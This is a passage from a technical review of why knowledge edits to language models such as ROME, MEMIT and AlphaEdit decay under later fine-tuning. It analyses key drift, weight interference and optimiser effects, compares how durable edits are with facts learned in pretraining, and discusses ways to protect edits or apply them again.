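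Key drift can expose an edit to interference that would not otherwise affect it. The D in the worked example equals the column (0.5, −0.5) times the row (1, 0), so it describes training on a key in the same direction as k*. If the training data instead uses only the perpendicular key (0, 1), then D = [[0, 0.5], [0, −0.5]]. This D has no effect with the original key. With the drifted key (0.6, 0.8), it adds (0.4, −0.4), so the layer returns (0.4, 0.8) and the margin is 0.4, even lower than before.

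With Adam, the usual optimiser, a training key can disturb an edit even if it doesn't overlap with the edit's key. Adam rescales the change to each weight separately by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On its first step, this makes all changes roughly equal in size, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the training key is (3, 1) and the edit's key is (1, −3), which is perpendicular to it. Plain gradient descent would change each row of the matrix in proportion to (3, 1), which doesn't affect the output for the edit's key, but Adam would change each row in proportion to (1, 1), which does. Cheng and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay.

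Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, regardless of the data. In full fine-tuning this shrinks the edit too, and unrelated data provides no training signal to restore it. But the effect is tiny at normal settings. With a learning rate of 0.00005, a decay coefficient of 0.01 and 8,000 updates, the total shrinkage is about 0.4%. In LoRA, the decay acts on the adapter's matrices A and B, so it pulls the model back towards the edited weights and if anything protects the edit.

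LoRA can also disturb an edit for a different reason. Its matrix B starts at zero and its matrix A starts with random numbers, so the first update changes only B. The overlap kᵢᵀk* in the formula for Dk* then becomes (Akᵢ)ᵀ(Ak*), up to a constant. This is the overlap between the two keys after A reduces each one to r random combinations of its entries. With r = 8, the rank Cheng and colleagues used, two perpendicular keys of equal length typically have an overlap of about 0.35, positive or negative, on a scale where two identical keys average 1. Unrelated training data can therefore disturb an edit even when its keys are perpendicular to the edited key.

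Besides the difference in how much GPT-J learned, this might be one reason LoRA often removed more edits than full fine-tuning. Repeating the LoRA runs with several random starting values for A and with higher ranks would test the idea. If random overlap is important, runs with different starting values should erase different edits, and fewer edits should be lost as the rank grows.

### Does training write freely into AlphaEdit's null space?

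Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit edits decay more than MEMIT edits. They argue that AlphaEdit's null space, which preserved facts don't use, doesn't affect the model's outputs during fine-tuning and so doesn't affect the loss. Training can then write new or conflicting information there without penalty, which disrupts the edits.

The algebra doesn't support this argument for plain gradient descent. The lack of a penalty on changes in the null space doesn't cause training to make them. If the training keys have no component in the null space, the gradient there is also zero, so D leaves those directions unchanged. AlphaEdit's changes would then be the part of the matrix least disturbed by training.

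Adam and LoRA do write into such directions as a side effect, so the conclusion could be right for a different reason, but that reason would not be specific to AlphaEdit. Weight interference adds the same term, Dk', to the output whichever method wrote the edit. If training disturbs the output for a subject's key by a given amount, it disturbs a MEMIT edit of the same fact equally. AlphaEdit could lose more only if its edits began with smaller margins, its keys drifted in a more damaging way, or its edits led training to a different D.

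Key drift is the more promising version of the argument. For a single fact, AlphaEdit's update is a multiple of the gap vector times the row (Pk*)ᵀ, so Pk* takes the place that C⁻¹k* has in ROME. As *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, the update's output is almost zero for a key that lies in directions crowded with existing keys. Training that moves a subject's key towards those directions would therefore suppress its edit. The projection also weakens an edit from the start if much of the edit's own key lies in those directions.

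In the toy case, the projection P deletes the first entry, so the edit depends only on the second. Drift that halves the second entry also halves the edit. The same drift weakens a ROME edit by 45%, and a MEMIT edit of a single fact by the same amount, because MEMIT's row points in the same direction as ROME's. Both methods already rely on rarely used directions, so the projection adds little extra risk in this example.

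AlphaEdit's edits may also not occupy a special region at all. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the projection matrix for Llama 3 8B Instruct is close to the identity matrix, so it leaves updates almost unchanged. Only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold for removal. When Yang and colleagues switched off the projection but kept the penalty on the size of the update, success on edited, rephrased and unrelated prompts hardly changed across most of the settings they tried. Changing the penalty from 0.00001 to 10 made a large difference. Lowering the threshold, so that the projection removed more directions, protected unrelated facts better but made the edits fail more often.

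A nearly unchanged matrix could still remove much of a particular key if that key lay along the few deleted directions. Comparing results with the projection on and off is therefore better evidence than the matrix's appearance. However, this comparison measures success right after editing, and Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune the models afterwards.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, built from the preserved keys, typically has full rank, so every direction is used to some extent and no true null space exists. They made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and measured how far the edited matrix's outputs for the preserved keys had moved. AlphaEdit's error grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. Ordinary text evidently uses the directions in which AlphaEdit writes, so those directions can affect the loss during fine-tuning.

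Both studies used Llama 3, whereas the claim about decay is based on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, whose keys may be distributed differently. However, Cheng and colleagues' results also count against free writing as the full explanation. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, they trained only the non-edited layers. AlphaEdit edits were still lost, although training wrote nothing into the edited matrices. Where AlphaEdit was more fragile than MEMIT, as on Llama 2, the methods' different penalties are at least as likely a cause as the null space. One could test the original claim by splitting D into the part inside the null space, DP, and the remainder, then removing each in turn to see which removal restores the edits.

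### What the activations show

Cheng and colleagues also compared each layer's activations (the vectors it produces) in the original, edited and fine-tuned copies of the models, using 40 prompts that ask about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks. They report that fine-tuning shifts the activations further than editing does, that editing shifts them mainly from the edited layers onward, and that the two kinds of shift are nearly perpendicular. They conclude that fine-tuning overwrites the small, local changes an edit makes.

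The appendix to their 2025 manuscript gives the figures by model, but the labels for the average and standard deviation rows seem to be swapped. For example, one "average" of 0.09 is listed for a set of values whose minimum is 0.44. The table below swaps the labels back. Similarity is the cosine between two shifts, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions.

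| Average over layers | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of shift, edited copy | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Size of shift, edited and fine-tuned copy | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Similarity of editing and fine-tuning shifts | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of fine-tuning shifts with and without an earlier edit | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Only GPT-2 XL shows a much larger shift after fine-tuning. For the other two models the shifts are about equal, and the 0.57 for Llama 2 can't be right as it stands, because the maximum listed for the same values is 0.30. The last row fits the conclusion that fine-tuning moves a model in much the same direction whether or not someone has edited it first. (The manuscript's text describes this similarity as the lowest in one paragraph and the highest in another. The figures support "highest".)

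The design of the size comparison also favours fine-tuning. The manuscript averages over both groups of prompts, including those from the fine-tuning tasks, which fine-tuning should affect strongly and a good edit should barely affect. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts about edited facts and only the subject's last token, where the edit acts.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is what one would expect from two unrelated changes. A perpendicular shift can either weaken or strengthen an edit. In the worked example, the edit shifts the output by (−1, 2), to (0, 2). Adding the shift (4, 2), which is perpendicular to the editing shift and twice as long, gives (4, 4) and reduces the margin from 2 to 0. Adding the opposite shift, (−4, −2), which is also perpendicular, raises the margin from 2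 to 4. The effect depends on how a shift changes the difference between the competing answers, which can't be determined from its angle to the editing shift.

A large perpendicular shift could still weaken an edit through normalisation. Transformer layers rescale the hidden state before using it, so a large addition in any direction makes the edit a smaller share of what the next layer receives. If the perpendicular shift is twice as long as the edit's own shift, the edit's share of the combined vector's length falls from 100% to about 45%. Larger fine-tuning shifts would then contribute directly to the loss of edits, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

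They compared 20 prompts whose edits survived with 20 whose edits did not. The surviving edits had caused larger shifts when they were made. Weight interference would produce this pattern, because Dk' is the same size whether the edit is strong or weak, and a strong edit can withstand more of it. But the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how common the target word is or how firmly the model held its old answer. The result on directions is harder to use because the text reports that erased edits align more with fine-tuning, while the figure's description implies that stable edits do.

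Cheng and colleagues also mapped the activations with UMAP, a method that reduces long vectors to points on a plane. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it distorts larger distances. The map can suggest that the fine-tuned copies form a separate cluster, but it can't show how far the activations moved in the original space or whether the movement changed any answers.

### Finding the cause of a lost edit

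These activation results are all correlational. Activations move and edits disappear during fine-tuning, but the measurements don't show that a particular movement made a particular edit fail. Experiments that control which layers the training can change give stronger evidence. Wen and Zhang report experiments of this kind in *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), and so do Cheng and colleagues. When Cheng and colleagues froze Llama 2's edited layers, AlphaEdit edits still failed, so edits can be lost without weight interference. Such runs can't fully separate key drift from changed readout unless the trained layers are all before the edit or all after it.

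Unmerged LoRA adapters would allow a more direct test on a model that has already lost an edit. Switching off the adapters on the edited matrices removes D, switching off those in earlier layers restores the original key, and switching off those in later layers restores the original readout. If one of these steps makes the model answer "Apple" again, the change it reversed was necessary for that loss. Neither research team reports such a test.

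The combined effect might not equal the sum of the separate effects. In the worked example, removing D from the damaged model raises the margin from 0.6 to 1.2, and restoring the key instead raises it to 1.0. Doing both raises the margin by 1.4, more than the 1.0 total of the separate gains. Some edits may come back only when two of the changes are undone together, so an experimenter would have to test the steps in combination as well as one at a time.

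## Are facts learned in pretraining more durable?

Wen and Zhang tested 100 pretrained facts in the same models that carried their edits. In GPT-2 XL, editing reduced the retention rate of these facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed through all four kinds of later training. The edits started at 100% and usually ended lower than the pretrained facts, although MALMEN edits matched them on three of the four tasks. In Llama 3 8B, between 81.7% and 83.1% of pretrained facts remained after instruction tuning, depending on the editing method. Only MALMEN's edits lasted about as well.

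With MALMEN, the pretrained facts and the edits both lost 20 points, but Wen and Zhang point out that the losses came at different stages. The pretrained facts dropped during editing and then held steady, while the edits dropped during the later training.

The 20-point drop after editing is odd. Four very different editors produced nearly the same drop, and so did fine-tuning an unedited copy. If editing and training each destroyed a fifth of the facts independently, the two together should have destroyed more than a fifth. ROME also did much less damage in other tests. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL hardly affected questions about other subjects with the same relation. The correct answer scored higher than the edit's target on 77.2% of them, compared with 79.6% before the edit.

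Perhaps the same fragile fifth of the facts fails under any disturbance. If so, later training alone removes about as many pretrained facts from an unedited model as it does MALMEN edits, and the two are about equally durable. Or the way the facts were selected may have differed in some detail from the retention test, so that even the original model would fail on a fifth of them. In that case, later training removed almost no pretrained facts, and every editor's edits were less durable than those facts. Running the retention test on the original model would show which explanation is right.

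Cheng and colleagues' comparison with unedited models also suggests that pretrained facts are more durable than edits. LoRA fine-tuning changed the zsRE scores of unedited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL by less than 0.1 points, but lowered the scores of copies with 100 or 10,000 MEMIT edits by between 10 and 42 points. However, a score can stay stable when a model loses and gains equal numbers of facts, and full fine-tuning of Llama 2 seems to have erased pretrained facts along with the edits.

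### Why a confident edit can still be fragile

The edits faded even though they started with much higher probabilities than the pretrained facts. ROME's target objects started above 99% on average, while Wen and Zhang report about 60% for the pretrained facts in their main text and 41% in their appendix. By the appendix figures, the average pretrained fact was about 4.4 times as likely as its nearest rival, whereas "Apple" was 248 times as likely as "Nokia" after the Windows Mobile edit. Training had to shift the odds much further to displace "Apple", and did so within one pass.

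The high starting probability results from the editing procedure. Wen and Zhang ran single-layer fine-tuning until the loss on the new fact fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability above 99%. An edit that meets this threshold gives the new fact a high probability even if the fact fits poorly with the rest of what the model has learned.

Zhang and colleagues call the result editing overfit, meaning that the model gives the target object even where it makes no sense. After an edit that names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. Their benchmark, EVOKE, tests whether edits work and includes four kinds of question whose correct answer is unrelated to the target. The table shows the average probability GPT-J gave the target on three of those kinds.

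| GPT-J | Same subject, other relation | Multi-step question | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.63% | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| ROME | 54.15% | 41.03% | 2.51% |
| MEMIT | 33.45% | 25.80% | 0.95% |

ROME and MEMIT tie the target mainly to the subject, which makes sense because their keys don't depend on the relation. A model edited with ROME to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft is therefore quite likely to answer "Steve Jobs" when asked when Microsoft was founded. On questions of this kind, the correct answer had an average probability of only 1.8%.

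This explains the confidence but may not explain the fragility, because Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune their edited models afterwards. They developed a variant of ROME that trains the edited model to behave like an unedited model that has just read the new fact in its prompt. The variant cut the 54.15% in the table to 10.18%, and every edit still worked. Fine-tuning copies of the same model, some edited with ROME and others with the variant, would show whether less overfitted edits last longer.

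Confidence may still help explain why some edits survive fine-tuning and others don't. Cheng and colleagues found that surviving edits had shifted the model's activations more than lost ones had.

### Is the comparison fair?

The pretrained facts were atypical because each correct answer had to be at least 0.1 more probable than its nearest rival. It seems that only 1,434 facts in CounterFact's training split met this threshold for GPT-2 XL, compared with 4,939 for Llama 3 8B. The result therefore applies to facts the model predicts by a clear margin. A fact whose answer leads by only 0.02 might be no more durable than an edit.

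Small samples matter less for ROME than for MALMEN. With 50 edits and 100 pretrained facts, ROME's gap of 45 points in Llama 3 8B is almost six standard errors, and the gap of 20 points for single-layer fine-tuning is about 2.5. For MALMEN the uncertainty is about ±13 points, so despite the tie, the true difference could be sizeable in either direction.

A harder problem is that every edit contradicted something the model had learned well, as the selection rule required. Pretrained facts have no such competing answer. Contradicting a true fact can't be the whole explanation, because zsRE edits have true targets and also decay. But the model may have had a different answer there too, as it did for the lichen family Ramalinaceae. A fairer test would edit in facts about invented subjects, for which the model has no old answer, and compare them with pretrained facts that have the same lead.

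### Many phrasings

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because they appear in many different wordings during training, while an editor typically works from one. In the closest test, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues took partly trained checkpoints of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and continued pretraining with invented passages mixed in, including one about a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 updates, either in identical form or in a different paraphrase each time. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 updates.

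They measured how much of the gain in log-probability remained. If R is the remaining fraction and t counts the updates since the peak after the last exposure, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁).

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but their formula gives a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time, whereas a power law would need a logarithm on both axes. Their other figures only make sense if the logarithm is to base 10. A decay constant a of 0.25 then means the model loses a quarter of the original gain between updates 10 and 100, and the same amount again between updates 100 and 1,000.

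The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Exact" tests a sentence from the passage, "reworded" tests a paraphrase of it, and "combined" tests a conclusion that draws on several sentences.

| Pretraining so far | Repeated: exact | Repeated: reworded | Repeated: combined | Paraphrased: exact | Paraphrased: reworded | Paraphrased: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
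| 170 billion tokens | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly in seven of the nine comparisons, but the average difference is small, 0.19 for paraphrased passages against 0.22 for repeated ones. The table comes from runs with a batch size of 2,048, meaning that each update used 2,048 text sequences. The advantage disappears with a batch size of 128, where the averages are 0.28 for paraphrased and 0.27 for repeated passages. The fine-tuning runs that eroded edits used batches of 64 to 256, so varied wording may do little to protect a fact under the conditions in which edits were lost.

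Extending the fitted lines to zero gives an estimate of when the model would lose the whole gain. For repeated passages in the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the estimate is about 100 billion tokens with large batches and 3 billion with small ones. Both are far beyond the 1,500 updates that Chang and colleagues observed.

Later work confirmed the basic pattern in *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation. Recall of inserted text peaked after the text last appeared in training, then declined. Models given the text only early in training recalled it less well than models given it late.

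The evidence on wording is mixed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* compared training on repeated statements with training on varied examples. With varied examples, there were only three facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any test question. But in that study, the training data for later facts mattered more than the data for the original fact, so varied wording may have helped mostly by making later training less disruptive.

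Applying this to edits is further complicated because ordinary training on many phrasings would also spread the fact over many layers. To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment would have to keep the editor, the layer and the starting probability the same, and vary only the number of phrasings used to compute the edit.

### Storage in more layers

Wen and Zhang's other explanation is that an edit is stored in one place, while a pretrained fact is spread over several layers. They tested this by editing layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuning only five neighbouring layers at a time. This damaged the edits most when the five layers were centred on layer 10, and less when they were further away. The model retained pretrained facts about equally well whichever layers were trained.

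The average would be flat if pretrained facts had no single vulnerable place. It would also be flat if each of the 100 facts were stored in only a few layers, with different facts in different layers, because training any five layers would then damage a few of the facts. Results for individual facts would distinguish these cases, since a fact stored in one place should have its own weak layer.

The results from these editing methods don't clearly support the idea that spreading a fact over more layers makes it more durable, either. MALMEN and MEMIT both spread each edit over six layers, but only MALMEN's edits lasted well. A cleaner test would use MEMIT to write the same single fact into one, three or six layers, with the same starting probability in each case.

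### Volume of training data

A pretrained fact may also last because far more training text supports it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar theory, about whole datasets rather than individual facts, to explain why alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe, is easy to undo.

The theory treats a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be a large dataset such as the pretraining data, D₂ a much smaller one such as the alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller disturbance. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The main theorem states that as D₃ grows,

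dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|.

The vertical bars give the size of a dataset, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, the model's fit to D₂ worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less. They call this property elasticity.

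The reason is easiest to see in a model that predicts from the combined frequencies in all the data. D₁ dominates those frequencies, so the model's predictions are close to the best possible for D₁. Because they are near that optimum, a small change to them barely raises the loss on D₁. The predictions are far from the best for D₂, so the same change can raise the loss on D₂ much more.

The proof assumes a model of roughly this kind, which learns the exact frequencies of short token sequences. It also assumes that these frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare, and that the model trains on all three datasets together. Real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and doesn't reuse the pretraining data, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

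In their fine-tuning experiments, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive stages of alignment training and trained each one on the outputs of another. Moving a model back to an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive or safe text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive or safe examples lost that behavior faster at first. This initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

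The theory doesn't apply well to single facts, because an edit isn't a share of the training data, as D₂ is. If 999 texts attribute Windows Mobile to Microsoft and one attributes it to Apple, a model that matches the combined frequencies gives "Apple" a probability of 0.1%, whereas the edited model gave it 99.2%. The experiments also undo alignment by training on data that opposes it, while edits fade under fine-tuning on unrelated data. Finally, a model that reverts to its pretraining should answer "Microsoft" again, but the edited model switched to "Intel", and original answers rarely returned in the 50 edits that Wen and Zhang followed.

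Some evidence also suggests that more pretraining does not always make knowledge more durable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, continued training OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts and found that later checkpoints lost more of their earlier performance. As pretraining went on, the models relied on a narrower set of MLP neurons, so new training may have overwritten the same weights more often. Strengthening inactive neurons in the final checkpoint reduced the forgetting, which supports this explanation. However, that checkpoint still did worse than one from the middle of pretraining.

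Kim and colleagues measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, some of which mainly test common sense, so a particular fact might still become more durable as the model sees it more often. OLMo's training data is public, so one could test this directly by counting how often each fact appears, choosing facts with the same lead in probability, and checking whether the frequent ones survive fine-tuning better.

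### How much does ordinary post-training remove?

Developers often fine-tune commercial and open models on far more data than the experiments on edits used. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and wrongly after it, much as EFR does for edits.

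Most of their questions are multiple-choice, so they subtract the losses expected from lucky guesses. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of all answers go from right to wrong. The estimated share of lucky guesses before training is 20%/3, or 6.7%, and 30% of those should fail afterwards. That removes two points and leaves 8%. (The paper's own version of this example gives about 6%, which doesn't match its formula.)

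Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low (below 10%) to moderate (10% to 20%) forgetting overall, with the most on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason usually caused little forgetting, but losses were moderate in general knowledge and high in culture. Larger models generally forgot less. Factual knowledge therefore seems to be among the more vulnerable parts of what a model learns in pretraining, even if it outlasts most edits.

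*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also found more forgetting in small models and with larger fine-tuning datasets. It measures forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text. Because this loss is an average, we can't use it to tell which facts the model forgot, or whether it forgot any.

### Lost facts and hidden facts

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still store the fact. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put correct answers inside Python programs, while other models answered with a number when the answer should have been a letter. Some of the forgetting they measured is probably a failure to follow the format.

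A model can also retain a fact in its weights but fail to give it as an answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports that facts learned from repeated statements kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability after the model could no longer give them as answers. When the model failed, it usually gave the most recently learned fact instead.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new biographies whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even without further training on A. Recall then slowly declined.

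They explain the collapse with a simple model in which every key has a part in common with all the others:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is the shared direction, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on new facts acts on the shared part, so it moves the hidden states for all the old facts in the same direction. This favours the new kind of answer and hides the old ones, but the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shared shift starts to interfere with recalling them too, because normalisation shrinks the part of each hidden state that identifies a particular fact. Training then reverses the shift, and the model can recall many old facts again. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the lasting loss.

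Palit and colleagues restored old facts that fine-tuning had hidden in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. They did not test edits, but a shared shift should affect any fact whose key contains the shared part, whether the fact came from pretraining or an editor. The shift therefore doesn't explain why edits are less durable, though it could mean that some lost edits are only hidden.

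"Apple" didn't return during the two passes that Wen and Zhang recorded, but varied web text may not push answers in one direction strongly enough to cause this kind of collapse. Removing the shared direction from the weight updates of an edited and fine-tuned model would show how many of the lost edits remain in the model.

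## Can an edit be made to last, or be deliberately removed?

To keep edits from fading, Wen and Zhang tried writing each new fact into the model in many different wordings. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they report that edits made with enough paraphrases survive later fine-tuning at least as well as pretrained facts do. That does not mean every edit survives, since only about 80% of pretrained facts passed the same test in GPT-2 XL.

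Paraphrases also help a model learn a fact in the first place. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), every model tested became steadily more accurate on new facts as the number of paraphrases in the training data rose. That study didn't measure whether the facts survived later training. Better learning can't easily explain why paraphrases make edits last longer, because Wen and Zhang's ROME edits already gave the target object a probability above 99% on the edited prompt. Paraphrases must therefore improve something that this probability doesn't measure.

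They may give the edit several independent routes to the answer. Suppose an edit adds 2 to the target's margin through a single key, and later training multiplies that contribution by a random factor with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The margin then averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If a rival answer takes over whenever the margin falls below 0.4, the edit fails about 16% of the time. Now suppose four keys each contribute a quarter of the margin and drift independently. The average is still 1.2, but the standard deviation halves and the failure rate drops to about 2%. (These numbers are invented, and real keys probably don't drift independently.)

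If this is the reason, paraphrases should help some editors more than others. Fine-tuning on many wordings changes the weights through the keys of many tokens, including the tokens that express the relation. ROME uses only the subject's key, which is the same for "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" and "Windows Mobile 6.5 is a product of". Paraphrases like these could improve the value that ROME stores, but the edit would still depend on one key.

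Editing research also uses the word "paraphrase" for quite different things. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Pure Fine-Tuning*, train the model to raise only the probability of the object given the prompt. They train on random paraphrases to make an edit carry over to new prompts and on random other facts to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. But their paraphrases are the original prompt with randomly generated words in front. ROME similarly averages over random prefixes, and its edits were still among the least durable. Random opening words are evidently not enough to make an edit last, so real rewording probably matters more.

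More paraphrases can also mean more training on the fact. Researchers could separate the effect of varied wording from that of extra training by training one copy of a model on fifty wordings of the fact and another on fifty repetitions of a single wording, with the same number of updates, and then fine-tuning both on the same unrelated data.

### Shielding the edit during training

The other approach is to change the later fine-tuning. Freezing layers near the edit helped preserve edits in Wen and Zhang's experiments, though it limits how much the model can learn. Cheng and colleagues propose two less restrictive protections but tested neither.

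The first is a penalty on changes to the activations of the edited layers. In its simplest form, training would minimise

L = L_task + β Σₓ ‖h(x) − h_ed(x)‖².

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, h_ed(x) is the edited layer's output for prompt x before fine-tuning, h(x) is that layer's current output, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the choice of prompts x. If they are the fine-tuning examples, the penalty limits what the model can learn from them and may not cover the edited subject. Using prompts about the edited facts protects the outputs that the edits changed, but whoever does the fine-tuning then needs a list of the edits.

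Even with the right prompts, the penalty covers only two of the three ways in which training can weaken an edit. In the earlier worked example, key drift and weight interference moved the layer's output from (0, 2) to (0.3, 0.9). The penalty for this shift would be 0.3² + 1.1² = 1.30, so training would tend to undo it. But if a later layer stops using the value properly, the edited layer's output doesn't change and the penalty is zero. The penalty also depends only on the size of a shift, not on whether it harms or helps the edit. It is 20 for both (4, 2) and (−4, −2), although the first shift eliminates the edit's margin and the second doubles it.

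Anyone who has the list of edits could instead mix the edited statements into the fine-tuning data. That would also train the later layers to keep producing the right answer, while still allowing the model's activations to change in harmless ways.

Cheng and colleagues' second proposal borrows AlphaEdit's idea and reverses its purpose. AlphaEdit projects an edit away from old knowledge, whereas here the projection would keep fine-tuning away from the edit. For a single edit with key k*, one can replace the training change D with

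D' = D(I − k*k*ᵀ / ‖k*‖²).

Then D'k* = 0, so the edited matrix still returns the same value for k* however long training lasts.

The proposal is to project updates away from the "KE-related parameters", but it doesn't specify exactly what to protect. To preserve the edit, the projection has to use the key, k*. The phrase could also be read as the edit's own row in the weights, C⁻¹k*, but protecting that row doesn't protect the edit. In the toy case where k* = (1, 1) and C has entries 9 and 1, the edit's row points along (1/9, 1). A training change whose rows point along (1, −1/9) is perpendicular to it and would pass the projection. Its product with k* is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9, so it would still change the output for the edited subject substantially.

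The projection also has to apply to the optimiser's final step, because Adam can turn a gradient perpendicular to k* into a step that isn't. The fix is simpler with LoRA, because multiplying the matrix A by the projection leaves the adapter with no effect on k*.

Key drift is a harder problem. The projection protects only the output for the old key, so once the key has drifted, changes that the projection let through during training could harm the edit. Preventing the drift would require constraints on earlier layers as well.

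Large sets of edits would also use up the available directions. Keys in GPT-J have 16,384 entries, so protecting 10,000 facts with independent keys would leave only 6,384 directions for training in each edited matrix. A subject's key also varies with the text before it, so protection should ideally cover several keys per fact. Two independent keys for each of 10,000 facts would impose more constraints than there are directions, and exact protection would then prevent any training of that matrix.

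### Editing again, or storing the fact elsewhere

A developer can also accept that the edit will fade and repeat it after fine-tuning. This takes little computation for a few facts, since ROME takes about two seconds per fact. More of the effort goes into keeping a record of every edit, testing every fine-tuned model and editing again after each new round of training.

Re-editing means computing the edit again after fine-tuning. Adding the saved change from the original edit, Λuᵀ, to a fine-tuned copy of the unedited model leads to the same interference and key drift as editing before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes the matrix W by D, the result is W + D + Λuᵀ, the same matrix as when the edit comes first and training then adds the same D. Running ROME again avoids these problems because it measures the subject's new key and finds a value that works with the changed later layers.

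Another advantage of editing last is that the edit can't interfere with what the model learns in fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues found that editing a model first made the later fine-tuning somewhat less effective. The average loss in task performance was 14.69% with full fine-tuning, 6.02% with LoRA and 6.88% with DoRA. Most of the loss under full fine-tuning came from Llama 2, which lost 37.27%. GPT-2 XL lost nothing, but that result means little because the model hardly learned the task even without edits. An edit made after fine-tuning might still damage a skill the model has just acquired, and neither research team tested that order.

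Another way to avoid the problem is to store edits outside the weights. Wen and Zhang describe SERAC, which keeps edits in a separate memory. A classifier decides whether a question concerns a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using that edit, and otherwise the original model answers. Fine-tuning the original model can't weaken the stored edits because that model doesn't answer questions about them.

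An edit's survival then depends on the classifier recognising when the edit applies. A question about the company that made Windows Mobile is easy to match, but a question about the home city of that company's founder may not be. Answers about edited facts also come from a model that wasn't fine-tuned, so they may lack the format or tone that fine-tuning added. Retrieving the fact and adding it to the prompt avoids this second problem, but relies on the fine-tuned model still following the prompt.

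Wen and Zhang, like Cheng and colleagues, studied only methods that change the weights, so neither team compared memory-based methods with ordinary edits under the same fine-tuning. Memory-based methods also did worst in the free-writing tests in *The Mirage of Model Editing*.

### More thorough training on the new fact

Several newer methods replace the quick, local edit with something closer to ordinary training. Their results are often impressive, but they don't measure whether an edit survives unrelated fine-tuning.

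Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that fine-tuning has a bad reputation as an editing method because researchers have used it badly. Editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return, which Yang, Tang and colleagues call a depth-first pipeline. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set repeatedly, which they call a breadth-first pipeline.

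They compared the two on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 zsRE facts, using FT-M, an existing fine-tuning editor. The table divides the facts into five groups of 200, in the order the depth-first version learned them, and shows the share of edits in each group that were successful at the end.

| Training order | First group | Second | Third | Fourth | Last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time | 51% | 71% | 76% | 86% | 96% |
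| All facts together, repeatedly | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

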